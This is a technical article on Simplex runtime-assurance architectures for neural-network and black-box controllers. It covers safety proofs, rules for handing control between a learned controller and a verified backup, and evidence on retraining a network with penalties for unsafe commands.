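# Simplex architectures for neural-network and black-box controllers

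## The original Simplex design and what it assumes

The Simplex architecture organizes control software for machines that can do physical damage. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a baseline controller, which has a safety proof but is simpler and usually slower or more cautious. A small trusted component, the decision module, selects which controller's command reaches the machine. It lets the advanced controller run until that controller's next command would put the machine in a state from which the baseline controller could no longer keep it safe, and then it switches to the baseline controller. Engineers class the design as runtime assurance because safety rests on checks during operation, so the advanced controller needs no proof.

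Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which can be a vehicle, a power inverter, or an insulin pump together with the patient who wears it. The plant's state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes its condition at one moment. The software runs in control periods, fixed intervals that might last a few milliseconds or a full second. In each period, the sensors measure the state, the controllers compute their commands, the decision module tests the advanced controller's command, and the software sends one command to the plant.

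### A tool for safe upgrades

Simplex was originally designed to solve an industrial problem unrelated to machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories and defense systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the whole operation. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager turned down a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

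The standard protection was to run identical software on several computers and take a majority vote, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the new version. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox and resolved it by letting the versions differ. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both meet the same requirements on the plant, so an old, reliable controller can protect the plant if a new one fails.

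Their demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited visitors to rewrite the controller while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and reported that these changes could improve control but not worsen it. This was a fairly bold demonstration, but not a measured trial. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the same idea to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing, again aiming to change the controller without stopping the equipment.

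Lui Sha summarized the general principle in a 2001 article as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting routine but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a checker confirms that its output is in order and the slow one takes over when the output is wrong or late. Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's system instead checks where the command would lead. It rejects the command if it might carry the plant out of the range that the simple controller can stabilize, and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older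 747, and the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

### The recoverable region and the one-step test

Checking only whether a command leads to a safe next state is not enough, because plants have inertia and it may be too late to act once an unsafe state is one step away (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

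The decision module therefore needs a stricter set of states. Write s for the state, a for a command, and f(s, a) for the state one control period later. Let β(s) be the command that the baseline controller gives in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states with two properties:

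- R contains no state from U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well.

The second property means that the plant never leaves R while the baseline controller is in control. R depends on the baseline controller, and a more capable one generally has a larger R. A smaller set with the same two properties also works but leads to more interventions.

An action a is unrecoverable in state s if it could take the plant out of R within one control period. The decision module applies a forward switching condition, a test that must be true for every unrecoverable action. The test may also be true for some recoverable actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

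The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in R at the start of a control period. If the decision module lets the advanced controller's command through, the forward switching condition was false, so the command was recoverable and the next state is in R. If the module sends the baseline controller's command instead, the next state is in R by the second property. A plant that starts in R therefore stays in R, and it never reaches an unsafe state because R contains none.

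The argument does not depend on how the advanced controller picks its commands, so they could come from a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator. Because a physical plant keeps moving between commands, a careful test covers the whole period between them and not just its end.

Phan and colleagues list several ways to carry out the test. The crudest method shrinks R by the maximum distance the state could move in one period and switches whenever the plant is outside the smaller region, regardless of the command. If the plant model is deterministic, the decision module can simulate the proposed command for one period and check the resulting state. If the model allows for uncertainty, the module computes the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in after that period, and switches if any of those states lies outside R.

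A vehicle heading for a wall illustrates the test. Its baseline controller brakes at the maximum deceleration of 2 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 2) meters, so R is the set of states in which this distance is less than the distance to the wall. The vehicle is 10 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the control period is 1 s. It needs 4 m to stop, so its state is in R.

Suppose the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Over the next second the vehicle would cover 5 m and reach 6 m/s. It would then be 5 m from the wall but need 9 m to stop, so the action is unrecoverable and the decision module hands control to the brakes. If the advanced controller had proposed to coast, the vehicle would cover 4 m and still be moving at 4 m/s. It would then be 6 m from the wall and need only 4 m to stop, so the decision module would allow the command. The highest acceleration it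 would allow is about 0.74 m/s².

Checking the end of the period is enough here. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the spare distance stays constant, and any gentler command reduces it. The spare distance therefore never increases, so if the vehicle is in R at the end of the second, it was in R throughout.

### What the design takes for granted

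The original design rests on seven assumptions.

1. Somebody has proved the baseline controller safe in advance. For the braking vehicle this takes a line of algebra. When the plant's equations and its safety limits are linear, Mehmood and colleagues note, designers can obtain a baseline controller and a decision module by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of optimization problem. For nonlinear plants they know of no direct method, and their own architecture does without the advance proof.

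2. Somebody has computed the recoverable region in advance. A common tool is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy: it falls steadily while the baseline controller drives, so the plant cannot climb out of the set of states where the function is below a chosen value. Errors in the two directions have different costs. As Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, put it, too large an estimate is unsafe, and too small an estimate makes the decision module switch early and wastes the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for finding such regions in advance scale badly to complex plants and may greatly underestimate the true region.

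3. The model of the plant is accurate, and disturbances stay within known bounds. If a wet road cuts the vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s takes 8 m, and the coasting command that passed the test ends in a collision. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, make the general point that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original design no longer works. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. That is a fair defense of Simplex against its rivals, but it does not help the vehicle on the wet road.

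4. The decision module knows the state. Sha and colleagues assumed from the start that the plant's states are observable. In the example, a range sensor that reads more than 2 m too long is enough to turn the approved coasting command into a crash. Where sensors show only part of the state, software can often reconstruct the rest from past states and actions, but Phan and colleagues call that process error-prone.

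5. The checks finish in time. A correct verdict that arrives after the control period has ended is useless. The 1995 design dealt with this through real-time scheduling theory, and one of its options was to give the safety software priority over the application software on the same processor. Sha's later paper adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software.

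6. Nobody corrects the advanced controller. The design treats it as a black box. After a dangerous command the decision module takes control away, and the controller that produced the command stays exactly as it was.

7. The switch stays switched until a person resets it. Phan and colleagues describe this as the traditional arrangement, and their Neural Simplex adds a rule for handing control back.

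The safety proof depends on the first five assumptions, and removing any of them without a replacement leaves a gap in the induction. The proof does not need the last two, since it still holds if the advanced controller changes every period and the switch can move back, provided the test runs each time. But the last two reduce performance. After coasting for one second, the vehicle is 6 m from the wall. A second coasting command would leave it 2 m away when it needs 4 m to stop, so the baseline controller brakes. The vehicle stops safely 2 m from the wall and stays there until someone resets it.

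That was a sensible tradeoff for a software upgrade, since a new module that had just issued a dangerous command was probably broken and engineers would want to look at it. Some systems in the Simplex family work differently. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, where the "advanced controller" is the pilot. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. In May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a turn.

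### Neural networks as advanced controllers

Many of the neural networks now used as advanced controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step the network, or agent, observes the state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also estimate an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy and these value estimates, and algorithms such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extend it to continuous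 commands like a steering angle or a dose of insulin. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it takes some bad actions during training, and on a physical plant these can injure someone.

Such networks are hard to verify because, as Hobbs and colleagues write, their complexity and changing nature often rule out rigorous guarantees. This is a reason to use Simplex, since the proof does not depend on the advanced controller. It becomes a problem when designers want to use a network as one of the trusted components. A network may be the best available backup, which conflicts with assumption 1, or it may estimate the plant's state from camera images, which conflicts with assumption 4.

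Networks can also keep learning after deployment. Mehmood and colleagues consider classical verification poorly suited to systems that learn in the field. A proof about a network need not hold after the network learns more, but the Simplex induction still does. Each rejected command, together with the state in which it occurred, is an example of a mistake that could be used to steer the learning, but under assumption 6 the original design does not use it.

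Phan and colleagues observe that when a plant has many possible states, initial training may not cover them thoroughly. A network can therefore control the plant well for a long time and then produce one bad command in a rare state it has hardly seen. This kind of fault differs from a broken upgrade, and assumption 7 is poorly suited to it, because a single lapse leaves the weaker controller in charge for the rest of the mission.

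Researchers still build on Simplex despite all this. In the October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues use it as the runtime layer for vehicles, drones and robots that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current language and vision systems. They argue that verifying such models directly runs into severe problems of scale and specification, because correct behavior in open-ended tasks is hard even to write down. In their proposal, the learned system may suggest anything, but its commands reach the plant only while the safety conditions hold. The proposal keeps assumption 1, since the fallback is still a verified controller with a modest job, such as emergency braking or holding a drone in a safe hover.

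## Neural Simplex: when the network loses control and when it gets it back

Neural Simplex adapts the original design to advanced controllers that are neural networks. Phan and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at a conference in 2020. Software corrects the network after it issues a dangerous command, and the decision module can later return control to the network without a person resetting the switch.

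Three of the four components of Neural Simplex are familiar: a neural controller, a verified baseline controller and a verified decision module. The fourth is the adaptation module, which retrains the network while the baseline controller controls the plant. During retraining, the network runs in shadow mode, meaning it still computes a command in every control period, but the command goes to a simulation instead of the plant.

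Retraining makes it sensible to return control to the network, since an unchanged network would probably repeat its mistake in a similar state. Returning control can also mean that the baseline controller runs only for short periods, so its designers can concentrate on safety and accept mediocre performance.

### The rule for who drives

Write FSC(s, a) for the forward switching condition, applied to state s and proposed command a. The requirement that it catch every unrecoverable command then reads

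f(s, a) ∉ R ⇒ FSC(s, a).

It can be computed with a shrunken region, a one-period simulation or a reachable set, and Phan and colleagues use simulation in their case studies. One case study is an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Its decision module does not store R, and its baseline controller turns the pump off. The module simulates the network's proposed dose for one period, then simulates the pump staying off until the patient's glucose stops falling. If the lowest glucose level is still in the safe range, the dose is recoverable.

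Write RSC(s) for the reverse switching condition, the test for returning control. In each period t, with state sₜ and network command aₜ, the decision module follows a rule with three cases:

1. If the network was in control in the previous period and FSC(sₜ, aₜ) is true, the baseline controller takes over.
2. If the baseline controller was in control in the previous period and RSC(sₜ) is true, the network takes over.
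3. Otherwise, the same controller stays in control.

Neural Simplex returns control to the network only when the plant's state is in a region well inside the one where the network may control the plant, which itself lies inside R. If control returned as soon as FSC became false, it could flip back and forth near the boundary, with the baseline controller moving the plant slightly inward and the network pushing it out again. Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching on and off at different temperatures.

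### Two tests for returning control

The first test is a simulation of the network driving the plant. Let π be the network's policy with its current parameters. Starting from the real state sₜ, the decision module computes the states that would follow if the network had control, and applies FSC to the network's command in each of them. RSC(sₜ) is true if

FSC(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)) is false for every k from t to t + T,

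where s′ₜ = sₜ and s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)). Phan and colleagues use this test for the artificial pancreas and for an inverted pendulum, with T = 10 for the pancreas. If the plant's behavior is partly random, a single simulated run is not enough. They suggest using a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, but warn that this may take too much computation.

The second test measures how far the plant is from trouble. With d as a measure of distance between states and ε as a chosen margin, RSC(sₜ) is true if

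inf { d(sₜ, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) is true } > ε.

The infimum here is the distance to the nearest state in which the network would trigger a forward switch. In both the preprint and the conference version, Phan and colleagues printed a supremum instead, which is the distance to the farthest such state. This must be a slip, because their text describes a plant "sufficiently far" from the switching boundary. A module programmed with the formula as printed would return control almost everywhere, even in a state where the network's next command was unrecoverable, as long as another such state was far away.

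Even the correct formula is hard to use directly, because it requires knowing what the network would do in every state, and each retraining update can move the boundary. In the case study that uses this test, a small rover drives to a target among obstacles. Its state consists of 36 numbers: position, heading, speed and the readings of 32 distance sensors. Phan and colleagues replace the formula with a threshold on the smallest sensor reading.

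The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and has a control period of 0.1 s. At full speed it needs 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. The designers want it to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for obstacles that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. A full-speed state is therefore recoverable if the smallest sensor reading is at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. The decision module applies this limit to the predicted state at the end of the period. A rover heading straight for an obstacle covers 0.08 m per period, so the module switches controllers when the rover is between 0.41 and 0.49 m away.

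The threshold for returning control adds the distance the rover could cover in five periods at top speed, 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 m. The network gets control back when the smallest reading is at least 0.81 m. According to Phan and colleagues, this rules out a forward switch for the next four periods.

The return threshold stays at 0.81 m even when the rover has stopped, although a stationary rover is recoverable at 0.21 m, so braking alone would rarely return control to the network. The baseline controller also picks a safe heading at random, turns the rover and drives it until it is clear of obstacles. In a passage narrower than about 1.8 m, the 0.2 m wide rover could never have 0.81 m free on both sides, so the baseline controller would have to drive the whole way.

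### The unchecked step at hand-back

The decision module checks the forward switching condition (FSC) only when the network is already in control. In case 2 of the rule, the module tests the state, returns control to the network, and sends the network's command to the plant in the same period without checking that command against the FSC. It resumes checking the FSC in the next period.

The choice of return condition can affect safety, so Phan and colleagues' statement that it does not is wrong when taken on its own. Suppose the baseline controller is driving the earlier vehicle, 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the return condition is only that the plant is in R. The condition is true, so the network takes over. If the network's first command is the full acceleration that the forward test would have rejected, the vehicle leaves R. One second later, FSC is true and the baseline controller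 brakes, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 4 m/s.

A requirement that Phan and colleagues state before their two tests excludes this example. Whenever RSC(s) is true, FSC(s, a) must be false for every command a. The choice among return conditions that meet this requirement affects only performance. But the safety proof needs FSC to be false only for the command that the network is about to send, so the requirement is stricter than necessary.

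The simulation test meets this weaker requirement because its first check, at k = t, applies FSC to that command. The remaining T checks only reduce switching, since the ordinary forward test will cover those later periods. The test does not meet the stricter requirement, which is an advantage because it can return control to a network that is about to coast, even in a state where accelerating would be unsafe.

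The forward test's guarantee holds only if the simulated command and the real one are the same. In the equations of Phan and colleagues, the network's parameters stay fixed during any period in which it is in control, so the network that passes the test can be the one that controls the plant. A program that retrained the network after the test would lose the guarantee. The architecture also allows networks that choose commands partly at random. For these, the decision module would have to check the command it will send, since a second draw could be different. As in any forward test, the plant model must also be accurate for one period.

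The appendix on the pendulum describes the return test as a ten-step simulation with no "safety violations". This is weaker than the main text's test for the same case study, which requires ten steps without a forward switch, because a pendulum can leave R and still take more than ten steps to break a safety limit. The appendix may just be loosely worded, but the weaker test would not be safe.

The distance test, with the infimum, also rules out an unrecoverable first command. If the network would trigger a forward switch in the current state, that state is itself the nearest bad state, so the distance is zero and the test fails. This again assumes that the network tested is the one that takes control. The rover's threshold is more robust because its guarantee holds for any network, including one that has just changed. Whatever the command, the smallest reading can drop by only about 0.08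 m in the first period after the return, from 0.81 to roughly 0.73 m, which is still far above the 0.41 m limit. This version meets the stricter requirement, but it keeps the baseline controller in charge for long periods in tight spaces.

Applying the forward test in every period, including the one in which control returns, would be a small change to the rule and would make the original claim true for any return condition. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, do this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Their learned controller drives only if the predicted next state under its command lies in the baseline controller's safe region and a minimum time has passed since the last takeover. The first condition provides safety and the second limits back-and-forth switching, so a badly chosen waiting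 time cannot let an unrecoverable command through.

### SOTER and other return rules

Phan and colleagues found little earlier work on returning control to the advanced controller. They cite a 2016 paper by Johnson, Bak, Caccamo and Sha that briefly recommends switching back only when the forward condition is false, and perhaps under a stricter condition. Another 2016 paper, by Vivekanandan and co-authors, mentions waiting until the advanced controller's outputs have stabilized. Stable outputs are weak evidence of safety, since they can still be unsafe.

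The most developed predecessor came from Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. The programmer specifies two sets of states. The larger one, φ_safe, plays the role of R, because the baseline controller must be able to keep the plant inside it forever. The smaller one, φ_safer, is where control may return. The two must satisfy this condition, with Δ as the decision module's period:

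From any state in φ_safer, no sequence of commands can take the plant out of φ_safe within 2Δ.

Desai and colleagues look two periods ahead because the components of a robot's software run on their own schedules. After the decision module orders a switch, the baseline controller might not run until almost a full period later. The extra period guarantees that the baseline controller runs at least once before the plant can leave φ_safe. The same margin makes it safe to hand control back to the advanced controller. Whatever the advanced controller does first, the plant stays in φ_safe for two periods, and the decision module runs again after one. The proof of the safety theorem uses this argument to cover the hand-back as a separate case, and the argument doesn't depend on the advanced controller's command.

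Phan and colleagues call this approach more conservative than theirs because it does not account for what the advanced controller would do. That is true compared with their simulation test, but the rover's threshold does not account for this either. If the rover's margin were two periods instead of five, its return distance would be 0.57 m, so their rule is more cautious for the rover.

A worst-case rule can also leave the baseline controller in control forever. Suppose the vehicle has braked to a halt 2 m from the wall. If it then accelerated toward the wall for two periods, it would cover 4 m, reach 4 m/s and need another 4 m to stop, so a rule like SOTER's would require more than 8 m of free space before returning control. A baseline controller that only brakes will never move the vehicle that far from the wall. The simulation test could return control at once if the network's proposed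 action would back the vehicle away.

Desai and colleagues address this by also requiring the baseline controller to eventually bring the plant into φ_safer from any state in φ_safe and keep it there for at least one period. This requirement is needed for performance but not for safety. Neural Simplex has no such requirement, so its theory does not guarantee that the network will ever regain control.

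They tested SOTER on a drone that had to visit a series of points. With the advanced controller alone, the trip took 10 seconds on average, but the drone could crash. It took 24 seconds with the baseline controller alone and 14 seconds with switching in both directions. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the advanced controller was in control more than 96% of the time. Baseline controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer had not run the baseline controller in time. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent this. The crashes do not contradict their theorem, which assumes correct timing (assumption 5), but they show that the drone can crash when that assumption fails.

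Two later papers from the Neural Simplex group treat the return condition differently. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each robot in a team its own decision module. The forward test checks whether the worst possible commands could take the robots out of the recoverable region within one period, and the return test applies the same worst-case rate of change over several periods. The forward condition is therefore false whenever control returns, which the safety proof uses. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) repeats the claim that the return condition does not affect safety, but its own return condition uses the current rate of change, which the network's first command could alter.

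### Learning when to switch

In the rules described so far, designers choose a margin or a horizon by hand. Phan and colleagues report that their systems were not very sensitive to these choices. Other researchers have tried to learn the whole switching policy by reinforcement learning.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch for a six-rotor drone whose backup was to cut the engines and open a parachute. The reward heavily penalized leaving the permitted area and lightly penalized unnecessary parachute use. Once the switch hands control to the backup, the backup keeps it until the flight ends. They restricted the switch to a weighted sum of hand-picked features because they considered a deep network too hard to verify for this role.

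In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Miller, Zeitler and colleagues describe a switch that chooses between the two controllers in every period, so it needs no separate return rule. The switch is designed to use the advanced controller as much as possible without ever reaching an unsafe state. They also presented a conference paper, *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning*, in 2024.

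They show with a three-state example that the standard forward test can fall short of this aim. In state 0, the baseline controller stays put and the advanced controller moves to state 1. In state 1, the advanced controller returns to state 0, but the baseline controller would cause an accident. Only state 0 is recoverable, so the standard test never lets the advanced controller act, even though it could safely act in every period. The switch can detect this only if it takes into account what the advanced controller will do next.

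Their method adds a penalty to the reward for reaching an unsafe state. For a deterministic plant with n possible states, a largest reward per period of r and a discount factor γ, the penalty is

−r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

If a fixed policy on such a plant ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within n periods, because after that it only repeats states it has already visited. The discounted penalty is then larger than all the reward a run could collect, so every unsafe policy has a negative return. If any safe policy exists, the optimal policy is therefore safe.

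This theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training is not guaranteed to find. Miller and colleagues also replaced n, the number of states, with the length of a training run, because n would make the penalty extremely large in a realistic plant. With their discount factor of 0.995 and runs of 400 periods, the penalty is about 1,500 times the largest reward, but the argument then covers only those 400 periods. The switch that replaces the trusted decision module is itself an unverified neural network with between half a million and two million parameters.

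The experimental results are mixed but fairly good. The learned switch had no failures in five vehicle and aircraft scenarios, each tested with 100 random trials. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for most safety-critical systems. In a cruise-control scenario, the learned switch used the advanced controller 65% of the time, against 20% for a reachability-based switch. This comparison is the fairest because it is the only one in which the reachability-based switch used the true recoverable region. In two other scenarios, one with an obstacle and one with a fleet of four aircraft, the reachability-based switch used the advanced controller more than the learned switch did.

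A designer could combine the two approaches by letting a learned policy decide when to return control while still running the forward test in every period. This would keep the safety proof, but also the performance loss in the three-state example.

### Which assumptions remain

Neural Simplex drops assumption 6, that nobody corrects the advanced controller, and assumption 7, that once the advanced controller loses control, it cannot regain it until a person resets the switch. It replaces assumption 7 with a condition for returning control, which must ensure that the advanced controller's first command doesn't lead to an unrecoverable state. The simulation test also requires the decision module to run the advanced controller on hypothetical states, which is possible with a network but not with a human pilot.

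The first five assumptions still apply. The baseline controller must be proved safe in advance, and the recoverable region must be known, although the artificial pancreas example relaxes assumption 2 by checking recoverability through simulation at runtime. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers see the full state, and they leave mismatch between the model and the real plant to future work. An inaccurate model does more harm here than in the original design, because the adaptation module also uses it to generate training examples.

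The forward test must still finish within the control period. The simulation test for returning control takes longer because it runs the network and the plant model over many steps, but it can safely finish late if the baseline controller stays in control until then.

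## Neural Simplex: retraining the network while the backup drives

The adaptation module of Neural Simplex retrains the network on the commands the network issues in shadow mode, including dangerous ones that never reach the plant.

### One period of retraining

While the baseline controller is in charge, the software goes through five steps in every control period:

1. The network computes a command aₜ for the plant's real state sₜ. The plant receives the baseline controller's command β(sₜ) instead.
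2. The adaptation module simulates the network's command for one period, which gives the state s′ = f(sₜ, aₜ).
3. It computes a reward r′ for that command.
4. It adds the sample (sₜ, aₜ, s′, r′) to a pool.
5. It runs the learning algorithm and updates the network's parameters.

In the next period, the module starts from the plant's new real state, not from s′, so each sample is a separate one-period experiment.

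The reward has two cases:

- r′ = r_unrecov, a large negative number, if FSC(sₜ, aₜ) is true.
- r′ = r_perf(sₜ, aₜ, s′), a measure of performance, otherwise.

In the rover study of Phan and colleagues, the reward for an unrecoverable command, r_unrecov, is −20,000. Reaching the target earns 10,000 points, and any other command loses 1 point plus 20 points per meter of distance to the target. At 5 m from the target, an ordinary command loses 101 points, so the penalty for an unrecoverable command is about 200 times as large. The module also penalizes recoverable commands that the forward test rejects, so a test that is too cautious will train the network to be too cautious as well.

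The command that caused the switch also goes into the pool. In the earlier example, the vehicle is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. The sample contains that state, the command to accelerate, the state that command leads to (5 m from the wall at 6 m/s), and the penalty.

Phan and colleagues use DDPG for the update, partly because it can learn from disconnected samples. DDPG trains an estimate of the action-value function Q alongside the policy. For samples drawn from the pool, it moves Q(s, a) toward r′ + γQ(s′, π(s′)), then adjusts the policy toward commands with higher estimated values. A penalized sample lowers the estimate for the dangerous command, which pushes the policy away from that command.

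### Which samples go into the pool

Phan and colleagues tried several variants of this procedure, including starting with an empty pool and starting with the samples from the network's initial training. Keeping the old samples made learning more stable, because new samples replaced them only gradually. It also let retraining begin immediately, without waiting for enough new data.

"Neural Simplex Architecture" also tests adding random noise to the network's commands in the samples, so that the pool includes commands close to the one the network prefers. The noise is added only in shadow mode, because noisy commands would make the real plant perform worse. The paper also compares collecting samples only under the baseline controller with collecting them in every period. Both the noise and the continuous collection made retraining more effective, which the paper attributes to more varied samples.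 In every variant, the network's parameters change only while the baseline controller is in control.

The baseline controller's commands never enter the pool. Phan and colleagues considered using them as examples for the network to copy, but the network might then perform like the baseline controller. The artificial pancreas is an extreme case, because its baseline controller only ever turns the pump off. The later Real-DRL architecture does learn from its backup's actions.

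### Replacing a dangerous command or penalizing it

Many safe-learning systems instead replace a dangerous command with a safe one, train the learner on the safe one, and carry on. Phan and colleagues compared this approach with their penalty method by training networks from scratch to balance an inverted pendulum on a moving cart. They used DDPG and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and trained each network for a million periods.

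In the replacement version, the baseline controller's command replaced each unrecoverable command, both on the plant and in the training data. In the penalty version, the learner trained on its own unrecoverable command, and the baseline controller then ended the run safely without contributing any samples. Phan and colleagues tested each finished network alone from the same 1,000 random starting states, stopping each run at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 periods.

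Both networks trained with replacement issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 periods on average, while both trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs. Replacing dangerous commands with random safe ones, instead of the baseline controller's, also led to failure in every run. One entry in the results for random replacements must be wrong, because it lists an average return of 183 for runs that averaged 1.93 periods, and the pendulum's reward is at most 10 per period.

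When the network proposes to accelerate and the decision module brakes instead, the vehicle ends up 7 m from the wall at 2 m/s. A replacement sample records only that braking led to this state, so the learner's estimate for accelerating remains a guess based on other samples. If the guess is too high, the policy keeps proposing to accelerate, and no later sample corrects it.

Some systems instead record the network's own command together with the result of the safe one. The vehicle's sample would then show accelerating as leading to a state 7 m from the wall at 2 m/s, which is accurate as long as the backup steps in but badly wrong without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related problem, action aliasing, in systems that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe commands map to the same safe command and earn the same reward,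 so the learner cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe command from a very unsafe one. The problem is worse with a fixed baseline controller, because every unsafe command in a given state leads to the same replacement.

The pendulum comparison is striking but has weaknesses. The reward for an unrecoverable command is 0, although Phan and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward. The learner is penalized because the run ends, and it loses all the reward it could still have earned, up to about 4,600 points. In the replacement version, the run continued. The two methods differed both in what the learner recorded and in whether a mistake ended the run, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. Phan and colleagues also report only one training run per algorithm and method. The 1,000 tests measure one network thoroughly, but they do not show how often the method produces a network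 like it.

Earlier work had also proposed penalizing a command without executing it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described a shield, a component that corrects a learner's unsafe actions. They proposed either penalizing the blocked action or giving it the reward of its replacement. Their method needed a finite set of states and actions, whereas Phan and colleagues applied penalties to continuous commands.

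### Later evidence on penalties

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) is the most direct later test. An ablation study changes one part of a system at a time to measure its effect. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. They repeated each setup with 10 random seeds (the starting values for the random numbers used in training) and tested the agents with and without the backup.

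Their results partly support Phan and colleagues. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), agents trained on the backup's commands kept the pendulum up without the backup for an average of only 65 of 200 periods, while agents from the other setups lasted all 200. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, designed to learn from samples generated by the policy it is training, and the backup's commands don't come from that policy.

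SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from actions it did not choose. Agents that trained with SAC on the backup's commands lasted all 200 periods without the backup. This is evidence against a general rule that replacement fails, especially since DDPG is also off-policy. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because this pendulum had looser limits and no cart, and SAC agents that trained without any backup also lasted all 200 periods.

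The docking task was harder. These are the PPO results in the two-dimensional version, using a backup with a precomputed safe region and testing the agents without it:

| Training method | Runs that docked | Periods per run that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| No backup, no penalty | 47% | 132 |
| No backup, penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Backup, own command recorded, no penalty | 83% | 155 |
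| Backup, own command recorded, penalty | 89% | 1.2 |
| Backup, backup's command recorded | 0% | 18, in runs of about 18 periods |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because both methods recorded the agent's own command and only one added a penalty. Agents trained without the penalty learned to dock but relied on the backup to enforce the speed limits. Adding the penalty removed nearly all speed-limit violations.

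The penalty did not always make agents independent of the backup. When the backup checked safety by simulating its own future behavior, penalized agents docked in 73% of runs with the backup and 46% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a backup always carries some risk of dependence, and that a penalty reduces the risk.

They list Neural Simplex as another setup but left testing it for future work. They also describe it as adding the backup's command to the training data, which Phan and colleagues say they never do. The study therefore supports using penalties, but it did not test the simulated outcomes that Neural Simplex stores alongside the penalties.

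In other experiments, too, the training data mattered more than the replacement itself. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five algorithms and ten seeds. Replacing unsafe commands worked better on average than the alternatives when the learner recorded its own command, and adding a penalty improved the results further. Replacement worked less well when the learner recorded the safe command instead, most clearly with PPO. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that agents trained behind a shield without feedback about unsafe actions failed to learn the safety rules.

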